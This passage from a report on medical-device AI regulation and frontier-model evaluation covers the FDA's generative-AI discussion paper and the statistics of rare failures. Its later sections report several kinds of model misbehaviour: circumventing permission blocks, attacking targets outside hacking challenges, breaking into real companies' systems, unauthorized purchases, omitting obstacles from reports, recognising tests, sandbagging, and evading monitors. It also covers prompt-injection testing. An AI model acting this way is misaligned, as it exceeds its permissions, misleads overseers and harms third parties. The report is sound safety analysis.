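| OsteoDetect's false alarms on wrists that had undergone surgery | Yes, and the company's own test showed them | Yes | Possibly |
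| Pneumonia models that recognized the hospital | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| COVID-19 models that relied on positioning | Only with edited or specially chosen images | Possibly | Yes, as a suspicion to test |
| Collapsed-lung models that rely on drains | Yes, if someone records the drains | Yes, with confirmed diagnoses | Yes, as a suspicion to test |
| Higher error rates for Black patients | Yes | Yes | Not with current methods |
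| Accuracy lost after a hospital buys a new scanner | Only if the test includes that scanner | Yes | Possibly, as a warning |
| TruDi's alleged errors in locating instruments | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| The HeartFlow analyst's mistake | No | Yes | No |

Understanding how the models worked would have helped most with the COVID-19 and collapsed-lung research models. It would have helped little with most of the authorized devices in the table. The benefit of mammography software, for instance, depended largely on how radiologists responded to its marks.

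Authorized devices may also rely on shortcuts. Researchers found shortcuts in their own models because they could retrain them, edit the images and inspect the models' internals. Few outsiders can do any of this with a commercial product, and many public summaries don't report accuracy by hospital, though that breakdown was enough to reveal the pneumonia model's shortcut.

The FDA could ask for many of the missing tests without asking for an explanation of how the model works. A reviewer who suspects that a program relies on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung can request its results on patients without drains. Reviewers can think of this test because they know that doctors use drains to treat the condition. They are much less likely to think of a faint noise pattern from one brand of scanner, and inspecting the model may be the best way to learn which test to request for a shortcut like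 that.

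## How the FDA is handling devices built on generative AI

A program that detects collapsed lungs has one task and gives one kind of answer, so a reviewer can ask for its results on patients without chest drains. Generative AI produces new text, speech or images, and a medical device that uses it may accept any question a patient asks. Many of these devices run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many tasks. The company that sells the device often doesn't own the foundation model.

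### What happens to the usual test

An ordinary validation study needs test cases that resemble the device's future patients, a right answer for each case, and a program that stays the same. The first two would be hard to get for a chatbot that advises people with chest pain, because people describe chest pain in many ways and several different replies to the same description could be good. Specialists may disagree about which of two replies is better, even if they agree on whether a wrist is broken. Sensitivity and specificity can still measure one part of the chatbot's performance, such as whether it sends people with heart attacks to a hospital, but not the rest of the conversation.

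The output of generative models is also usually partly random, so the same question can get a different reply each time. IDx-DR almost always gave the same result when operators photographed a patient again, but someone testing a chatbot would have to decide which differences in wording matter.

Rare mistakes are particularly hard to catch in testing. If a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one such mistake in n test conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With one dangerous mistake per 1,000 conversations, a test of 200 conversations would show none 82% of the time. The company would need to test about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

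A company that builds a device on someone else's model may not be able to see how the model's owner trained or evaluated it, or when the owner updates it, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The company may therefore be unable to show that its test cases were absent from the training data, which is a basic requirement for other devices. An update could also change the device after testing, even if the device maker changes nothing.

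The FDA raised these problems at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024. According to the FDA's summary, one of its scientists described three ways to evaluate generative devices: standard test sets, expert judgment, and grading by another model. Slides from FDA scientists describe research on checking whether the findings in an AI-written report also appear in a reference report. This would again allow something like a count of right and wrong answers, provided the reference report is correct and complete.

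RAPS reported that committee members and others at the meeting sometimes disagreed about whether the FDA should weigh in at all. A patient representative, Cordovano, told the committee that patients have "no idea" where AI is being used in their care, according to MedTech Dive. A second meeting, in November 2025, covered devices that diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions, including chatbots that may talk to patients without a clinician's oversight. In its briefing paper for that meeting, the FDA called the risks novel.

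### UpDoc: a language model around fixed rules

On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Its maker calls it the first cleared device in which patients talk to a language model. The review took 85 days, well under the median for AI-enabled devices that go through the 510(k) pathway.

In UpDoc, a clinician first enters a treatment plan, which includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then types in glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, or reports them by chatting or speaking with the "UpDoc Agent". The software calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc refers to "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning the same inputs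 always produce the same dose.

The FDA's summary lists both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "Not applicable". The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, states that "No clinical testing was performed." The company did test the software and its security, and it ran usability studies in which patients and clinicians attempted the critical tasks. The FDA's summary describes the results as adequate but doesn't give the number of participants or errors.

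UpDoc's predicate is the d-Nav System, an older insulin calculator into which patients type their readings. If UpDoc's rules calculate doses in much the same way, treating the calculation as familiar is reasonable. The conversation is new, and the public documents contain no figure for how often the agent records a patient's words correctly.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 115, the agent mishears it as 150, and the plan calls for more insulin above 130. The rules would then calculate the dose correctly from the wrong number, and they couldn't fix the error because 150 is a plausible reading. UpDoc limits the damage by capping dose changes at 20% by default, so a patient on 20 units would go no higher than 24. The app also locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover.

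The FDA also authorized a change control plan for UpDoc. The company can add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, new insulin products and new ways to enter data, as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic and the updated software passes every test. The decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five, and replacing the language model behind the agent isn't one of those five. The summary never mentions AI or a language model, so a device like UpDoc could easily be missing from the FDA's AI list.

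### Whether the FDA has authorized a generative device

Some observers don't count UpDoc as a generative AI device. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), describes UpDoc as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". Both accounts are compatible with the maker's claim, because UpDoc contains a language model that talks to patients, but the FDA didn't have to decide whether a language model can choose an insulin dose.

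Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* identifies cleared Aidoc products whose public summaries name a foundation model. If a device built on such a model only flags suspected problems on a scan, the company can test it like any other flagging device, however general the model is. According to the article, manufacturers often describe new kinds of model in older terms, so nobody can get a full count of these devices from the summaries alone.

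The answer also depends on the definition of generative AI. The FDA defines it as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce "derived synthetic content", including images, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Read literally, this could cover some of the scan-cleaning software already on the FDA's list.

More ambitious products are in development. The FDA has given breakthrough designation to two tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report. This designation gives developers closer contact with reviewers but does not authorize the product. Other generative tools may never need authorization. The STAT opinion piece *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) argues that the FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support could let many tools that suggest diagnoses into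 clinics without FDA review.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions about how it should regulate generative devices. The paper isn't draft guidance and has no legal force. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's web page for it, states that the paper doesn't propose a policy or tell companies what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that a formal policy could be months or years away.

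The FDA starts with a chart that ranks each function of a device by risk. One axis measures how independently the function acts. The least independent functions only give information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. Functions at the next level direct an action, such as urging a patient to go to an emergency department. Those at the third level act under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent act alone. The other axis measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

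A function that acts alone isn't always the riskiest. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Advice on adjusting insulin ranks as high-risk even if the device only gives information. A future version of UpDoc in which the language model chose the dose would therefore probably face much stricter requirements than the current version did.

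The FDA would judge a device by what it does rather than how its maker describes it. A firm instruction would be just as directive with "talk to your doctor" added. The agency is also considering whether to rank a function higher if patients use it, since patients may be less able to spot a mistake. It is also considering whether to assess whole conversations, because a chatbot that begins with general facts may end by telling someone what to do.

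Covington points out that the chart doesn't specify whether a given program is a device, how the chart's regions correspond to the three legal classes, or how much evidence a device in each region needs.

### Ten abilities to test

The FDA suggests reviewing devices built on generative AI before sale with an approach modeled on how the medical profession examines doctors. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that a similar proposal had appeared earlier in *JAMA Health Forum*. One of the proposal's two authors directs global digital health strategy and regulatory affairs at Google, which sells foundation models.

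The company would first benchmark the device by running it through standard tests outside the clinic. The FDA lists ten abilities, and the company would test the ones that apply to its device. The examples come from Innolitics' account of the paper.

| Area | Ability | What a test might look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | False reassurance, slow warnings, or sending too many people to hospital |
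| Safety | Staying within its role | Giving in to manipulation, or refusing reasonable requests |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Mistakes about guidelines or drug interactions |
| Clinical skill | Gathering and analyzing information | Missing follow-up questions, or settling on a diagnosis too soon |
| Clinical skill | Measurement and calculation | Wrong doses for a patient's weight or kidney function |
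| Clinical skill | Communication | Wording that patients can't follow or that pressures them |
| Generalizability | Consistency | Different advice after a repeat or a rewording |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Worse results for some accents, dialects or levels of literacy |
| Agents only | Acting safely over several steps | Missed tool errors, or irreversible actions without human approval |

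The last row applies to agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps, often with other software. All ten abilities concern the device's behavior, not its internal workings.

The company would test the finished device, with its instructions, safety filters and user interface, rather than the foundation model alone. This makes sense because the same model can behave differently in two products, so a foundation model's high score on a medical exam wouldn't establish that any particular device is safe.

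Experts independent of both the device maker and the model's developer would grade the answers by criteria the device maker had set in advance. The FDA would expect the same of a language model used as the grader. Innolitics welcomes this because clinicians could grade perhaps 1,000 reports and a model could learn from their grades to grade the remaining 9,000. This could save a lot of work, but a grader trained on much the same text as the device might miss the device's mistakes. Innolitics recommends checking the grader against human judgments.

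The FDA also acknowledges problems with public test sets. The model may have seen the questions during training, the questions may have become so easy that they no longer separate good models from better ones, or they may not reflect real patients' cases. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA asks whether qualified outside organizations could keep sealed test sets, which would help most with the problem of models seeing the questions during training.

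### Confirmation in the clinic

Standard tests may not show how a device performs with real users, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, in increasing order of rigor:

1. *Retrospective evaluation*, in which the company runs the device on information from past patients.
2. *Shadow deployment*, in which the device runs in a working clinic but its outputs don't affect anyone's care.
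3. *Standardized patient interactions*, in which trained actors play patients.
4. *Clinician adjudication*, in which clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. *A prospective study*, which may be a randomized trial.

The FDA expects that some devices wouldn't need a prospective study. Viz.ai's test of ContaCT on stored scans resembles the form of study at the bottom of this scale, and the IDx-DR trial resembles the form at the top. Shadow deployment suits a device that drafts reports, because the company can compare each draft with what the radiologist wrote. It suits a chatbot less well, because a patient who never sees the chatbot's reply can't react to it or continue the conversation.

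When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. It also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care a patient would get without the device, which might come after a long wait for a specialist or not at all. The choice of comparison could decide the result, because a chatbot that gives worse advice than most doctors might still help people who can't see one. But it could harm people who would otherwise have made an appointment.

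In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) finds the five forms reasonable and notes that other kinds of device have used them. Her main criticism is that the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. A company normally writes down what its device must do first, then derives the passing scores from those requirements. The agency also leaves sample sizes open and asks for suggestions.

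### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most important question may be whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring after sale. The FDA's press release links the project to the Trump administration's aim of getting AI medical products to market faster.

Monitoring could include the company repeating the original benchmarks on a schedule and after each change to the model, independent clinicians reviewing samples of real conversations, and automatic checks for drift. The FDA also asks whether an AI supervisor could do some of this work, and how to evaluate that supervisor.

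Innolitics, a consultancy, argues strongly for doing less testing before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. A study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring covers the device as clinics use it and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics also argues that expensive early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Its clients are such companies, so it has a commercial interest in this position, but its argument about monitoring is sound. If the owner of a foundation model changes it overnight, repeating a benchmark every night is a good way to detect the change, which a study done before sale could not do.

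Monitoring is much less effective at catching rare harms. Suppose a chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000. If clinicians review 200 random conversations a month, they have an 18% chance each month of seeing a dangerous one, and it takes them five months on average to find one. By then about 250 patients would have received dangerous advice. The clinicians would do better if software first picked out suspicious conversations, but someone would have to measure how many dangerous ones it missed.

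Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to resolve some doubts about a device's effectiveness. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data. She also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for the monitoring, whereas the suggested testing before sale seems to fit existing procedures. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence before sale and couldn't enforce the monitoring afterward, patients would be using less proven devices without the monitoring meant to catch problems.

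### A confidential file on the foundation model

The FDA also asks about a way to get more information on foundation models that device makers can't inspect. A model's developer could voluntarily send the agency a confidential file, called a Foundation Model Device Master File, and let device makers cite it in their applications without seeing its contents. Suppliers in the drug industry use similar files, as MedTech Dive notes.

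According to Hall Render, a file could cover:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- supported uses, known limitations and ways the model fails
- results on health benchmarks, including results for subgroups
- safety guardrails, commitments about updates, and whether logs are available for audits

Nothing on this list is an account of the model's internal mechanisms, so the FDA's approach here is the same as for older devices.

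The file wouldn't authorize the foundation model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The commitments about updates could be the most useful part, since a device maker can't retest its product after a change it doesn't know about. But the FDA recognizes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Innolitics thinks a file could be a selling point. That might persuade a developer that wants medical customers, but one that earns nearly all its money elsewhere would still have little reason to submit a file.

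### Comments on the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The deadline was October 19, 2026.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, supports the two-axis chart but wants the FDA to refine it and not apply it to software that isn't legally a device. The Chamber warns that a badly calibrated system could delay useful products and discourage investment. Its members include developers of foundation models as well as device makers and hospitals.

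Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups say the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. Doctors would rather not be liable for a device's mistakes, but the position also has merit, because a doctor who sees one conversation at a time can't measure an error rate. For many products, though, one company makes the model and another sells the device, and the seller may know little about the model.

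### The TEMPO pilot

While it considers these questions, the FDA is using TEMPO, its pilot program on patient outcomes, to let some generative devices reach patients before authorization. According to the agency's page, *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization, while they collect data on patients. The exemption applies only to care under ACCESS, a Medicare program that makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions.

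The pilot isn't specifically for AI. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* names the four participants as Limbic, Dexcom, Cadence and SonderMind. Limbic's product, Unpacked, uses generative AI to provide cognitive behavioral therapy, and Dexcom's product uses it to give insights based on glucose readings. Cadence's software uses an algorithm to adjust blood pressure treatment. Innolitics believes Unpacked is the first generative AI device to do substantial clinical work in the United States with the FDA's explicit knowledge under an arrangement like this pilot.

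The FDA plans to choose up to about ten US manufacturers for the pilot in each of four areas of medicine, and it excludes devices with a potential for serious risk to patients. A clinician must supervise the treatment. The agency asks applicants for evidence that the device is adequately safe, a plan to reduce risks, performance goals, and a schedule for reporting problems. It expects participants to eventually apply for authorization using the data they collect.

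The best argument for the TEMPO pilot is that it could produce evidence about patients' health, which authorized devices usually lack. Participants have to propose goals for patient outcomes from the start. The FDA also presents the pilot as a way to expand access to care for chronic disease.

In *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a commentary on reporting by the health news site STAT, Yesil Science complains that medical AI is reaching patients before its safety is proven. A more specific concern is that the requirements the FDA might waive, according to its page, include those on informed consent and review by an ethics board. The page doesn't list which requirements the agency has waived for which company.

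A therapy chatbot also may not belong in a pilot program that excludes serious risks. The pilot's behavioral health area covers depression and anxiety, and some people with depression become suicidal. The FDA called the risks of such chatbots novel in November 2025 and admitted one to the pilot less than a year later. Clinician supervision helps only if the clinician learns about a dangerous conversation in time to intervene.

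The data may also be hard to interpret without a comparison group. Suppose half of the patients who use a therapy chatbot feel much better after three months. If 40% would have felt that much better without it, the chatbot helped about one patient in ten, but the company could report a success rate of 50%. The FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical plan, but its list of useful information doesn't include a comparison group.

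## Why test results say less about frontier models

The therapy chatbot in the FDA's pilot is harder to test than a program that reads X-rays, but its maker can tell the agency what it is for. General-purpose frontier models have no purpose that narrow, and many now work as agents. The table lists six conditions that make a device's test results informative and shows how well a general-purpose frontier model meets each one.

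| Condition | AI-enabled device | General-purpose frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated use | The labeling names the patients, the task and the equipment | Almost anything a person can do with a computer |
| Known right answer | A biopsy, a later scan or a panel of experts | Available for some tasks, such as mathematics |
| Test cases from the population served | Patients like those who will use the device | Users invent new tasks after release |
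| Errors limited to one patient at a time | Usually | One action by an agent can affect many people |
| Fixed version | Locked, or changed under an authorized plan | New versions within months, and changing tools and instructions |
| Behavior that doesn't depend on being tested | A retina program can't tell a trial from an ordinary clinic | Models sometimes recognize tests |

Devices often fall short of these conditions too. OsteoDetect's standalone test, for example, used images from a single site. A reviewer who notices this can ask for images from a second site, but gaps in a frontier model's tests are rarely so simple to fix.

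### Uses, answers and test cases

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the model as a tool for filling in tax forms, designing circuit boards, searching for apartments and much else. Skill at one of these tasks is weak evidence of skill at another.

Even tests of what looks like a single trait can give different results, so a perfect result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes several tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. In one, a second program had just blocked an action as unsafe, and Astra never tried to get around the block. In another, Astra met barriers such as a denied permission in simulated workplaces, and it looked for a way around them in 19% of runs.

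Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change how a model behaves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated network. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model attacked simulated targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI can't control what its customers type, whereas a device maker can put instructions for use in the labeling.

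The lack of a known right answer is mainly a problem for tests of conduct. Software can check a mathematical proof, but deciding whether an agent behaved properly during an hour of work takes judgment. OpenAI uses another language model to read Astra's reasoning and actions and rate any misbehavior from 0 to 4. This model's rating is a weaker reference standard than a biopsy. If the monitoring model catches only half of the serious cases, the true rate is twice the reported one.

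OpenAI has a substitute for drawing test cases from the population served. It took 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra redo that step with simulated tools. When another model compared each simulated version with the original, it picked the simulation as the real one 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or higher, which covers actions such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

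The comparison between the two models is fairly convincing because both did the same tasks. But the rate of about one flag per 1,600 tasks may not hold for the public. OpenAI acknowledges that outside users' tasks differ from its employees', and no archive contains the tasks people will invent once they have a more capable model.

### Errors that spread and versions that change

Each time IDx-DR misses a case of eye disease, one patient goes without treatment. The same fault may affect other patients, but clinics can stop using the device once someone notices.

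An agent with internet access can do damage in a single test run, whereas a validation study of stored X-rays can't hurt anyone. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the challenge in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026).

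Errors like these make a failure rate much less informative. Suppose a device makes a serious error once in 1,000 uses and each error harms one person. Over a million uses, it harms 1,000 people. A model that fails once in a million uses but harms 10,000 people each time causes ten times as much harm on average. A test with a few thousand cases would probably find the device's errors but miss the model's.

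Frontier models also change quickly. GPT-5.6 went live on July 9, 2026, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and published the system card for GPT-6.2 on November 17, 131 days after GPT-5.6 went live. The median 510(k) review of an AI-enabled device takes 134 days. If a regulator had started reviewing GPT-5.6 the day it went live and taken that long, OpenAI would have replaced the model twice before the review ended.

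A new version of a model isn't necessarily better in every respect. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The software around a model also affects its results. In simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, in 18.8% of tasks. When OpenAI gave the same model a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. Many customers write their own instructions, so results obtained with OpenAI's instructions may not hold for them.

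### The arithmetic of rare harms

The formula for catching a chatbot's rare mistakes also shows how much a clean record proves. If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate p is the value at which the chance of such a record, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column below is for a hypothetical model that people use 10 million times a day.

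| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures per day at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 10 |

If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim of one in a million.

Computers can run this many trials. In OpenAI's tests of computer use, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, so three million such tasks would take two million hours, or about eight days with 10,000 copies running at once. Judging the results is harder. If a human expert needed ten minutes for each one, the review would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person. In practice, another model has to do most of the judging, and any failures it misses limit what the test can show.

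None of the 54,218 tasks in OpenAI's simulation produced a level 4 flag, which marks misbehavior as part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, the rate is below 3/54,218, or about one in 18,000. If the monitor catches only half of such cases, the bound doubles to about one in 9,000. A few days after publication, OpenAI added a note to the system card clarifying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

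Many more trials may not help if few of them give the model a chance to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The first pass flagged only 9.2 million of those transcripts for possible signs of internet access, so a rate of four in 481 million would count many runs in which the model probably had no chance to fail this way. AISI's challenge gave the model a real opportunity to overstep in every run, and Mythos 5 did so in about a fifth of them.

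### When trials are not independent

The rule of three assumes that each trial gives new information about the failures that will occur in use. Suppose a tester creates three million trials by writing 3,000 scenarios and generating 1,000 variations of each. If the model responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, the tester effectively has 3,000 trials, and the bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. A milder form of this mistake made some of OsteoDetect's confidence intervals too narrow.

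A more serious problem is that some users deliberately search for ways to make frontier models fail, which patients don't do with an X-ray program. A phrase that makes a model give dangerous help might appear by chance in only one conversation out of a billion. A test of three million random conversations would have a 0.3% chance of including it. But once someone finds the phrase and posts it online, thousands of people may use it the same day. The failure rate then depends on how hard people look and how fast they share what they find, which a random sample of earlier conversations can't measure.

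Developers partly address this by attacking their own models. In one of OpenAI's tests, attackers planted malicious instructions in material that an agent would read, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 18 tries for an even chance of beating GPT-5.6 Sol and about 330 for Astra. That is an improvement, but software can make 330 attempts quickly, and a skilled attacker learns from failures. OpenAI therefore also runs a stricter test, which a model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series.

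### Models that recognize tests

The last condition in the table fails when a model can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A medical model that relies on a shortcut may also do better in a study than in a clinic, but only because the images differ, whereas a frontier model may respond to being tested.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In the simulation of employees' tasks, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran GPT-6 Astra through six scenarios designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage and found such remarks in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed. Apollo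 concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Test recognition has not risen steadily across OpenAI's models, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that future versions will always recognize tests unless the company changes course. Apollo found such recognition in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5, as Forkast notes. All these figures count only what a model writes down while reasoning, so they miss any recognition that it leaves unwritten.

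If a model can recognize tests, the bound from the rule of three can be much weaker. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Then only 300,000 of three million clean trials are evidence about its ordinary behavior, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the model recognizes every test, no number of clean trials provides evidence about ordinary use. The most important tests may also be the easiest to recognize, because a convenient chance to commit a serious crime looks contrived.

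Recognizing a test may also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, sometimes correctly, and still attacked outside targets. It might have held back on the real internet, but AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped. So when a model calls its target fake, testers can't infer that it would leave a real one alone.

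OpenAI tried to separate real improvement from the effect of test awareness by comparing the models only on tasks where neither mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is decent evidence that the improvement isn't only due to Astra recognizing tests, although either model could have recognized one without writing it down.

### Where performance evidence could still be enough

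Much of the trouble comes from letting a model do anything for anyone, so a company can restore most of the missing conditions by restricting the product. Suppose an insurer uses a frontier model only to sort incoming letters into 12 categories, with no internet access and no power to send anything. The insurer has a stated use, clerks who know the right category, and an archive of real letters to sample from. A wrong answer misplaces one letter. Two thousand test letters would be plenty, even though the same model could write malware in another setting. UpDoc's design is similar, since fixed rules calculate the insulin dose regardless of its language model's output. The test result supports only the restricted product, so the next company to use the model has to run its own test.

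The best performance-based argument for allowing broad use of a model is that it can't do certain dangerous things. If a model can't carry out a dangerous plan, a regulator doesn't need to know how often it would attempt one. Testers can show that a model is far from having a given ability with a few hundred hard tasks, rather than three million trials, if they give it good tools and have experts help it perform as well as it can.

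Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It later claims that known misalignment should cause little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment.

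METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

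Their judgment supports the use of performance evidence, because capability tests are a form of it. But the judgment will go out of date as models improve. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied on the models' limited capabilities, when the models were much weaker. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

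OpenAI can no longer argue that its models are too weak at hacking to be dangerous. It classifies Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

Tests meant to show that a model lacks an ability also depend on the model trying to do well. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose (called sandbagging), the model could evade monitors designed to detect it. Nobody has shown that Astra sandbags unprompted in capability tests, but a low score is weaker evidence of inability when a model can sandbag undetected.

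Staged release adds evidence from real use. If a model completes n real tasks without a serious failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/n, so another n tasks should bring at most about three failures. Ten times as many tasks could bring 30, and a thousand times as many could bring 3,000. To limit the damage, a developer should therefore expand in modest steps and leave enough time between them to find failures. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organizations first and planned to open it to all paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. That is long enough to catch common faults, but probably not rare ones or harms that take weeks to appear. Staged release is also unsuitable where even one failure would be intolerable.

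Monitoring can stop some failures before they do harm. OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, and OpenAI can see much more than a hospital that learns of a missed fracture only if the patient returns. If a model fails once in 10,000 tasks and a monitor stops 99% of the failures in time, one failure per million tasks gets through. This calculation assumes that the monitor is just as good at stopping the failures that matter most. But OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' did, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage, so a monitor might be more likely to miss a model that set out to do harm.

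These methods provide good evidence that a model is safe if it is used in a restricted product or is clearly too weak to cause a catastrophe. The evidence is much weaker for a highly capable agent in unrestricted use, because it then depends on monitors the agent may be able to evade and tests it may be able to recognize.

### What insight into the model could add

In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers can't settle whether models have dangerous tendencies while the models remain opaque, because a model that deceives people is hard to catch from its behavior alone. He proposed examining models' internals with something like a medical scan, which would find a wide range of problems and serve as a check independent of training. He set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most model problems this way by 2027.

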